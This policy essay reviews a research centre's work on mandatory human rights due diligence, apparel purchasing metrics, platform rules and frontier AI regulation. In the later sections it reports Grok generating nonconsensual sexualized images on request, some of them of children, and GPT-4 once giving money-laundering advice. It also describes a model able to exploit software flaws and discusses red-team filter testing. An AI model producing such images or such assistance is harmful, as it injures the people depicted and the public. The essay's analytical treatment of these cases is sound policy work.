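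She had some evidence from reporting laws that companies prefer to talk about procedure. In a 2019 study of reports under an EU disclosure law, more than 80% of companies focused on their human rights policies, while fewer than 40% focused on outcomes. Under California's law on slavery in supply chains, a company can comply by disclosing that it has made no effort.

She concluded from these premises that governments must set standards and metrics for each industry and penalize companies that persistently fail to meet them. Her model was workplace safety law in developed economies, where inspectors may read a factory's policies but ultimately measure its air quality. Companies would first get time and technical help to improve. Those that improved could receive tax rebates or priority for public contracts, while those that did not improve or hid their performance would face fines.

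French experience supports the link between clear standards and penalties. The 2017 law originally allowed fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Court struck them out because the duties were not clear and precise enough. Lucie Chatelain of Sherpa, a French NGO involved in negotiating the law, disputed that its central duty was vague. She told Richard-Carvajal that an open-ended duty to take adequate and effective measures can fit many situations and discourages box-ticking. Her objection is serious because a company that has to meet a numerical target may do only what improves the number.

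The conclusion also assumes that governments can measure what happens in factories abroad. Richard-Carvajal acknowledged that many countries do not collect reliable safety data, that harassment and discrimination are hard to measure without interviews, and that nobody agrees how far a buyer is responsible for its suppliers. She expected these problems to take years to resolve.

One kind of law already regulates results rather than process. Under a 2021 US act, customs officers presume that goods linked to China's Xinjiang region involve forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise. By 2024 they had detained more than 9,000 shipments worth $3.5 billion. But a company can redirect the goods to a country with weaker rules, and stopping a shipment does not compensate the workers.

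### The German supply chain law

Germany's law, in force since January 2023, was the most ambitious national law in Richard-Carvajal's survey. It covered an estimated 2,900 companies, compared with fewer than 200 under the French law. It listed nine due diligence measures and 11 human rights risks, and allowed fines of up to €8 million, or 2% of annual revenue for companies with revenue above €400 million. A federal agency, BAFA, enforced it.

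Her interviewees mostly liked BAFA. Janina Lukas, who ran ethics and social impact at the drug company Bayer, said it tried to understand companies' difficulties and wanted to improve conditions more than to assign blame. BAFA staff said they would go back to companies whose reports left gaps and could use sanctions if that failed. Markus Löning, a consultant, thought that companies were paying far more attention to human rights but that it was too early to judge whether the law was effective.

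Daniel Schönfelder, a German lawyer in the field, was more critical. He described companies sending superficial questionnaires to many direct suppliers, finding few risks and ignoring the serious problems further down the chain. The law made this easy because it required due diligence on indirect suppliers only if a company had "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation, and a company that never looks at its subcontractors will rarely have such knowledge. Such a rule would miss places like the unregistered workshops that the Center's surveyors found in Dhaka.

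These interviews are useful evidence of how companies and the regulator behaved in the law's first two years. They reveal little about working conditions, because Richard-Carvajal quoted no factory workers or suppliers on the law's effects. She wrote that the fines "could bite" but gave no example of a fine.

### The EU directive after its narrowing

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which governments approved in May 2024, fixed several of these weaknesses. It covered indirect suppliers, allowed fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue and required every member state to let victims sue companies that intentionally or negligently failed in their duties. It applied to about 5,300 companies. Richard-Carvajal wrote, "The direction has been set; there is no turning back," and used the directive to argue that the United States should pass its own law.

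Less than two years later, the EU scaled back the directive through Omnibus I, or Directive (EU) 2026/470. Legal Theory Blog's *Strampelli on the Omnibus I Directive and the EU Sustainable Finance Trilemma* (2026) describes the law as an attempt to balance sustainability with simplification. The EU published it on February 26, 2026, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026).

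The main changes were:

- The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million.
- The cap on fines fell to 3% of worldwide turnover, and companies do not have to comply until July 2029.
- Member states no longer have to create a right to sue for breaches of the directive, as Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, explained. She urged them to create one anyway.
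- Companies no longer have to adopt a climate transition plan under the directive, and they face limits on the information they can demand from business partners, according to Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*.

In the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026), EU governments presented simpler rules as a way to strengthen long-term competitiveness. Critics objected to how the law was made. *By invitation only* (2026), a study by Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that officials had relied on limited closed-door consultations dominated by large companies and US-linked interests. That finding is a problem for the Center's proposal, which would also have companies "centrally involved" in writing the standards. Companies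 can dominate a government's consultation much as MSI Integrity said they dominated voluntary initiatives.

The directive is still binding law, with national supervisors and penalties. What counts as adequate due diligence in a given industry remains largely unsettled. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *BHR practitioners, lawyers and academics call on EU to avoid further delays* records that practitioners have urged the EU not to delay its guidance further.

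### Nine metrics for clothing brands

In *Apparel Industry Purchasing Practice Metrics* (2026), the Center tried to show what industry metrics could look like. It announced nine measures of how brands treat their suppliers, covering planning, production and post-production, and consulted more than 70 people from brands, suppliers, investors, labor and other groups. Purchasing practices were a good choice of subject because MSI Integrity had found that only two of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives explicitly recognized the need for responsible purchasing.

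The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A New Approach to Evaluating Company Social Performance* (2018) contained an earlier draft with 13 indicators, including the share of spending that a brand pays in full within 60 days of delivery, the share of orders it cancels wholly or partly, and the average number of changes it makes to an order after the deadline for technical specifications.

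Suppose a brand buys $50 million of clothes in a year, pays in full within 60 days for $30 million of them, and cancels 40 of its 800 orders. It scores 60% on payment and 5% on cancellations. An auditor can check both figures against invoices and order records, and an investor can compare them with a rival's.

In the Center's terms, 60% is the value of a metric. A standard would be a rule such as "pay at least 95% within 60 days", and binding regulation would add a penalty for brands that stay below it. The Center calls on all garment companies to collect its nine metrics, but this would still be voluntary.

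The metrics also measure brands' conduct rather than workers' conditions. A brand can pay a factory on time while the factory underpays its workers. In 2018 the Center said it had moved away from indicators that directly measured workers' experience because experts told it that purchasing practices drove conditions in factories. It planned to test whether brands with better scores had suppliers with higher wages and less overtime. That test is essential because a brand could otherwise score well while workers saw no benefit. *Measuring Risk-based Human Rights Due Diligence*, by Judd and Kuruvilla, proposes 25 metrics that reduce this risk by covering labor outcomes as well as purchasing.

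### Do the Guiding Principles already require this?

Defenders of the Guiding Principles can reply that the Center is criticizing companies' poor use of the text more than the text itself. The "smart mix" has included mandatory measures from the start, so a binding law implements the Guiding Principles rather than replacing them. Under Principle 20, companies should also track whether their responses work, using suitable indicators, so a brand that writes a policy but never checks the factory has not completed due diligence.

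Richard-Carvajal conceded the first point outright, writing that the Guiding Principles "always envisaged" mandatory measures alongside voluntary ones. She conceded much less on the second, writing that due diligence under the Guiding Principles often focused "solely on company policies and internal processes". That is a fair complaint about many companies, but it leaves out the tracking duty in Principle 20. Baumann-Pauly and Glimcher listed that duty and still thought the principles too general to enforce.

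The defenders are right that the Guiding Principles cover results as well as process. But each company chooses its own indicators and decides what result is good enough. One brand can track how many managers it has trained while another tracks injuries, and a regulator cannot fail either of them. The Center's case is strongest when it rests on this lack of shared indicators and thresholds, and it does not need the claim that due diligence is only about process.

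### Process rules for platforms

The Center's position on factories is in tension with its proposal for US social media platforms. Richard-Carvajal rejected rules that check only a company's procedures. Two years earlier, Barrett and Warnke had proposed procedural adequacy, which checks a platform's procedures and leaves content decisions to the company.

Free-speech law explains much of the difference. A government can limit dust in a factory without restricting speech, but a limit on hateful posts would require platforms to remove speech that the First Amendment protects. A procedural rule at least has a chance of surviving in court.

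But US law cannot be the whole explanation, because the Center was also wary of strict content rules in Europe. Germany once required social media companies to remove illegal content, in clear cases within 24 hours, or risk penalties of up to €50 million. Richard-Carvajal called this requirement, which was close to a performance standard, "draconian" and warned that overly strict rules lead platforms to remove too much and discourage people from speaking. Extra fire exits in a factory harm nobody, but a platform that deletes too many posts silences people who broke no rule. This is a better reason for treating the two industries differently, and it applies in any country.

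It does not justify vague process rules, however. A regulator could require a platform to answer 95% of appeals within a week, or measure how often its moderators misapply the company's own rules, without deciding which lawful posts are acceptable. Either approach would still carry some legal risk in the United States. Baumann-Pauly and Glimcher had written that standards for social media would need to address privacy, free expression and how adequately companies respond to harmful content.

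The EU's Digital Services Act, which superseded the German law, also relies mainly on process. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, take steps to reduce them and publish information about their moderation and algorithms. This closes one loophole in procedural adequacy. An American platform could comply with Barrett and Warnke's plan by deleting a promise it did not want to keep, but a platform covered by these EU rules must address serious risks whatever it has promised.

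The European approach has the same weakness as due diligence, because the company makes the first assessment of its own risks. A platform could produce a long report on election disinformation and change very little. The regulator must then decide whether the platform's measures were adequate, much as a court must judge a clothing brand's due diligence.

The Center has also published a guide to 26 online safety regulations in 19 jurisdictions. With this many regulations, researchers could compare process rules with stricter ones, but they would need data on what happened to users to tell whether the rules made anyone safer.

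### What remains of cooperation

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights continued trying to persuade companies. It describes Posner's book *Conscience Incorporated* as a set of strategies and reforms to help businesses "align profitability with ethical responsibility". The Center began in 2013 with a similar assumption. The case for binding law is stronger where profitability and ethical responsibility do not align, as when a brand saves money by paying its suppliers late.

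The Center now also uses cooperation to shape regulation. In 2024 it launched a working group on gaming and regulation, which later sent comments to Brazil's data protection authority on draft guidance for a law protecting children online, according to a notice published with the summary of Richard-Carvajal's report. The group addressed which companies the law should cover and how to decide whether children are likely to use a service. Without clear definitions, a game developer may not know whether the law applies.

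## Generative and frontier AI, 2023–2026

The Center turned to AI in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with *Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023). Justin Hendrix runs Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. The paper aimed to avoid repeating what had happened with social media, whose leading companies were already rich and influential enough to escape sustained federal regulation by the time Congress began debating the industry in late 2017.

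### Eight risks of generative AI

The report covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or audio from a written prompt. It described eight risks.

| Risk | An example from the report |
|---|---|
| Secrecy and premature release | OpenAI did not disclose the size of its GPT-4 model or how it had built the training data |
| Disinformation | GPT-4 gave false or misleading answers in all 100 of a misinformation tracker's tests |
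| Cyberattacks | Europol warned that ChatGPT could help criminals who knew little about coding |
| Fraud and dangerous information | Before OpenAI retrained it, GPT-4 gave helpful advice on laundering money |
| Privacy violations | Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT from processing users' personal information |
| Bias and hate speech | The released GPT-4 still suggested a hostile tweet about Jews that might evade moderation |
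| Hallucination, or invented facts | Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made up papers |
| Damage to the news business | AI summaries in search engines could reduce visits to news sites |

Some of these were documented failures, and others, like the damage to news sites, were forecasts. The evidence on medical advice was mixed. Harvard researchers gave ChatGPT 48 descriptions of patients, and it diagnosed 88% of them correctly, compared with 96% for physicians and 54% for lay people. It did worse at judging how urgently a patient needed care.

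The report also described Kenyan contractors who earned $1.32 to $2 an hour labeling toxic material so that OpenAI could filter it out. Barrett and Hendrix compared this work to outsourced content moderation, but none of their nine recommendations addressed these workers' pay or health. The omission is strange because the center had first focused on factory workers and had asked Facebook to employ its moderators directly.

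Four of the recommendations were for companies. They should disclose their data sources and safety tests, test systems mainly in the lab before release, label AI-generated content, and make their systems "interpretable", so that designers can explain why a model behaves as it does. The other five were for government:

- enforce existing consumer, privacy, criminal and antitrust law against AI companies;
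- give the FTC or a new agency authority over digital industries, including AI;
- require more disclosure;
- pass a federal privacy law;
- fund computing power for public and academic researchers.

Barrett and Hendrix wanted to begin with "more vigorous self-regulation", which companies could start without waiting for Congress. This is hard to reconcile with Barrett's 2022 white paper, in which he had given up on self-regulation by platforms. It also conflicts with their description of an AI "arms race", because a company in such a race has little reason to slow down alone. In their account, Microsoft had disbanded an ethics team while its managers pushed to get new models to customers quickly.

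Their release rules were also far too strict for the industry to meet. They wrote that designers who can't explain why their risky systems act as they do should not release them. They also quoted IBM's chief executive saying that nobody could honestly call a large model explainable, so the rule, taken literally, would have kept every large language model off the market. A more workable version followed, in which companies test for specific flaws and withhold a model if they cannot reliably filter out harmful content.

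### Present harms and existential risk

In May 2023, more than 350 AI executives, scientists and engineers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Barrett and Hendrix answered that large language models did not themselves threaten humanity, and that the best way to prepare for more dangerous systems was to regulate the harms already visible. They expected rules for existing models to be a starting point for regulating later ones.

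This argument holds for some of their proposals. An agency with staff who can test a model for bias has some of the people it would need to test for worse harms, and interpretability research could help with both. But privacy law and labels on AI images would do little about a system that its developers could not control. The argument also depends on governments acting on the present harms and having time to learn from doing so.

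Later events made the two kinds of risk harder to separate. In 2023 Barrett and Hendrix quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, worrying that he could build a model very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that". In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in software used by banks, power grids and governments, and delayed its public release. The Center had rightly included cyberattacks in its list of ordinary harms, but the report mostly described unskilled criminals getting help with code.

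The report had also relied on the computer scientist Calvin Newport, who said that if a superintelligent system emerged, it would not be a large language model. The rapid progress of such models makes that assurance look much weaker now. The United States never carried out the preparation. Nearly three years after the report, Posner wrote in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* that no federal agency had the authority to limit the release of dangerous new technologies.

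### The 2024 elections

Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) similarly argued in *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* that the leading technological threat to that year's elections was the distribution of false and hateful posts on social media, ahead of the creation of new ones with AI.

Good evidence showed that platforms had lowered their defenses. Musk had fired about 80% of X's employees, and Meta had cut its elections team from more than 300 people to 60. In a 2022 test, researchers submitted 20 false election advertisements to each of three platforms. TikTok approved 18, Facebook seven and YouTube none. But none of this evidence measures how many voters a false post persuaded or compares AI-generated posts with ordinary ones, so the ranking was a matter of judgment.

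The part of the claim about AI held up that year. In October 2024 the Atlantic Council (2024) reported that few deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images or recordings of real people, had had the impact observers feared. Most people treated them more like memes than evidence. This doesn't show that distribution did more damage, and it is weak evidence about later elections. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, had told Barrett and colleagues that skeptics were focusing on the current state of the technology rather than where it was going.

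The distinction between creation and distribution has also become harder to apply. X now has its own chatbot, Grok, so one service can make a fake image and spread it.

### A worked case: Grok's sexual images

In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of women without the women's consent, and Grok did so. Some of the sexualized images were of children, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). The Center called for common rules across borders but did not analyze the case under the Guiding Principles, which distinguish between harms a company causes, harms it contributes to and harms it is only directly linked to.

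Here is one way to apply them:

- xAI, Musk's AI company, developed Grok. It at least contributes, because it supplied a system that makes the images on request. It arguably causes the harm, since its own product generates the picture.
- X put the system in front of its users and let them publish the results, so it contributes as the deployer.
- An investor that owns a small stake in xAI is directly linked through that business relationship. If the investor had pressed xAI to launch the feature without safeguards, it would have contributed.

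The user who typed the request is also responsible, but that does not remove the companies' responsibility. The Guiding Principles cover only states and companies, so the user's responsibility falls under criminal law.

Due diligence should have started before launch, with xAI asking what people might do with a tool that edits photographs, consulting groups that support victims of image abuse, and having testers try to get past the filters. xAI would give the people who found problems the power to delay the feature. After launch, it would track how often requests for abusive images succeeded and how long harmful images stayed online, and publish the results. The investor would ask for those figures and use its votes or the threat of selling its shares as leverage.

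Remedy is harder. X could remove the image along with reposts and copies, block further uploads, preserve evidence for the police and pay compensation, to which xAI should contribute. The complaint channel would have to be open to people without an X account, because Grok can harm women who have never used it. Even a fast response cannot retrieve copies that other people have already saved, so prevention matters more than it does for a late wage payment.

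X's response fell well short of this at first. On January 9, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026), it limited the feature to paying subscribers, who could still use it for abuse. On January 14 it announced further restrictions, including blocking users from making images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing in places where that is illegal. A block based on local law does not fully meet the Guiding Principles, under which the responsibility to respect rights does not depend on local law.

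Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the weekend of January 10. The UK's media regulator and California opened investigations, and 35 state attorneys general demanded that xAI stop the images. The United States had made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

The Guiding Principles tell a company to stop or prevent harm that it causes, and to deal with the most severe harms first, but they do not settle when xAI should have refused to release the feature. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to undress a real person in a photograph, and the filter stops 9,900 of them. If users then make 100,000 such requests a day, a filter with the same success rate lets through 1,000 images a day. The Guiding Principles do not say whether a 99% filter is good enough, or who decides.

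The Center had already found this gap in supply chains. For an image generator, a regulator could close it by requiring that an independent tester be able to produce a prohibited image in fewer than, say, one in 100,000 attempts, and that the company switch the feature off within hours if it fails the test. xAI could not comply with such a rule just by writing a policy, though the exact threshold would be debatable.

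### Posner's drug comparison

In November and December 2025, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published two commentaries that described the Trump administration's deregulation of AI as dangerous. In the same period, Posner's *Freedom and Democracy Are Compatible* (2025) called unregulated AI apps "social media platforms on steroids", and Posner complained that the largest technology companies lobbied both parties to avoid meaningful rules. By 2026, Barrett was no longer on the Center's staff list, and Posner was presenting its views on AI in *Forbes* columns.

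After the World Economic Forum in Davos, Posner (2026) made a milder proposal in *AI — The Post-Davos Agenda*. He rejected a choice between innovation without oversight and regulation that stifles competitiveness, and asked governments and technology companies to work together on a "third path" with ethical guardrails. This proposal resembles the Center's 2013 position and has the same weakness. Companies that spend heavily to prevent regulation are unlikely to help design regulation that constrains them.

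Mythos prompted a firmer position a few months later. Anthropic had shared the model with more than 40 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, so they could fix the flaws it found. Posner objected that this decision was the company's alone. He praised the EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, as an imperfect but serious attempt to balance innovation with safety and democratic accountability. California and New York require developers to disclose what their frontier (most capable) models can do, but Posner pointed out that neither state's regulators can pause a model's deployment or require the developer to reduce its risks.

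The comparison with drugs rests mainly on those two powers. A disclosure law lets the public know that a model is dangerous, while a drug regulator can keep a product off the market. Barrett and Hendrix had already made the same comparison in 2023, and AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* traces proposals for an AI agency, often modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), back to 2017.

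### What an approval test would involve

A drug trial tests one substance for a stated use at a stated dose. The manufacturer runs the trial. The FDA then reviews the data and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its customers keep finding more. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that a certifier would have to foresee every tool and setting, including tools that did not exist yet, and recommended continuous evaluation in the real world.

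That objection is strong against certifying a model as safe in general, but weaker against testing it for one dangerous ability. For Mythos, testers could give the model copies of banking and power-grid software, count the flaws it turned into working attacks, and then repeat the test with its safeguards on. The company could run the first round, but outside testers would have to repeat it, for the same reason that a factory should not audit itself. Government testers would need large computers, so the 2023 recommendation on public computing power still matters.

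The hardest part is setting the standard. A patient who takes a drug gets both its benefits and its side effects. The software companies that use Mythos to find flaws get the benefit, while the people harmed by an attack may never have heard of it, so a regulator would have to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. A standard that allowed no working attacks would also keep the model from the defenders who need it. Prescription may be a better comparison than approval, because a regulator could give defenders access first, much as Anthropic did, and decide about everyone else later.

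Delay can also do harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that slow approval of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, led to thousands of deaths a year. The equivalent harm for AI would be software left unrepaired because its owners could not use the best tool. According to *Leviathan Waking*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, praised OpenAI's broad release of GPT 5.5 because defenders could actually use the model, which he considered about as capable as Mythos. If he was right about its abilities, Anthropic's caution delayed broad access to such a model by only weeks, and an approval rule would have to cover every leading developer to achieve much.

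### The government acts without a standard

Soon after Posner wrote that the Trump administration showed no interest in filling the regulatory gap, it began to show some. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that included a voluntary 30-day testing program for frontier models before deployment.

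Later that month Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government then issued an export control directive that led the company to suspend access (Domino and Weedon, *Who Is AI Risk For?*, 2026). An analysis in Lawfare described the shutdown as a response to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in many openly available models. Fable was publicly available again by mid-July, according to Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called the export controls questionable.

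Both sides can use this episode. Posner's supporters can argue that the government already has the power to stop a release, so it would be better for a law to specify which test a model must pass and how a company can appeal. Opponents can answer that the same officials would run the new agency. The FTC's 2025 inquiry into social media raised the same problem. A published numerical standard would help, because a court could check whether one company's model had failed a test that its rivals' models had passed.

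### Positions in late 2026

In August 2026, Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* compared AI developers who warn about their own technology to the Manhattan Project scientists, who saw the dangers of the atomic bomb but lacked the power to limit its use. In 2023 the Center had warned that "hyperbole distracts from the task at hand", so its assessment of the danger had changed a good deal.

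Some human rights specialists think the debate has moved too far in that direction. Domino and Weedon argued in September that warnings of future catastrophe had crowded out discussion of AI's current effects on people's rights. In their view, treating risk as a technical property of models favors technical fixes over accountability and remedy. The Grok case supports them, since testing whether a model can attack a power grid would not have protected the women in those pictures. But while the two concerns need different tests, they have less need for different regulators.

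On October 6 the UN Human Rights Council, which had endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011, adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the Council's first resolution on AI and human rights, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Council resolutions do not bind companies, so this one cannot give anyone the power to stop a release.

More than 60 civil society organizations and experts want to go further than Posner and have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). A moratorium would temporarily stop all new models, including those that an approval system would allow.

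Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Much of this resembles drug approval, but the power to block training would apply before there was a product to approve, which matters if a model could do damage inside the company building it.

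Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that suit it and burden its competitors. Barrett and Hendrix had already warned in 2023 that companies often endorse regulation in general and then resist specific bills. In December 2024, when Trump chose Sacks as his AI adviser, the Center raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

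Amodei's plan is at least specific, and it would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. It could still amount to regulatory capture, depending on details such as who writes the tests, who pays for them, and whether small developers of less capable models are exempt. The Center's supply-chain proposals could be criticized on the same grounds because they give companies a central role in writing the standards.
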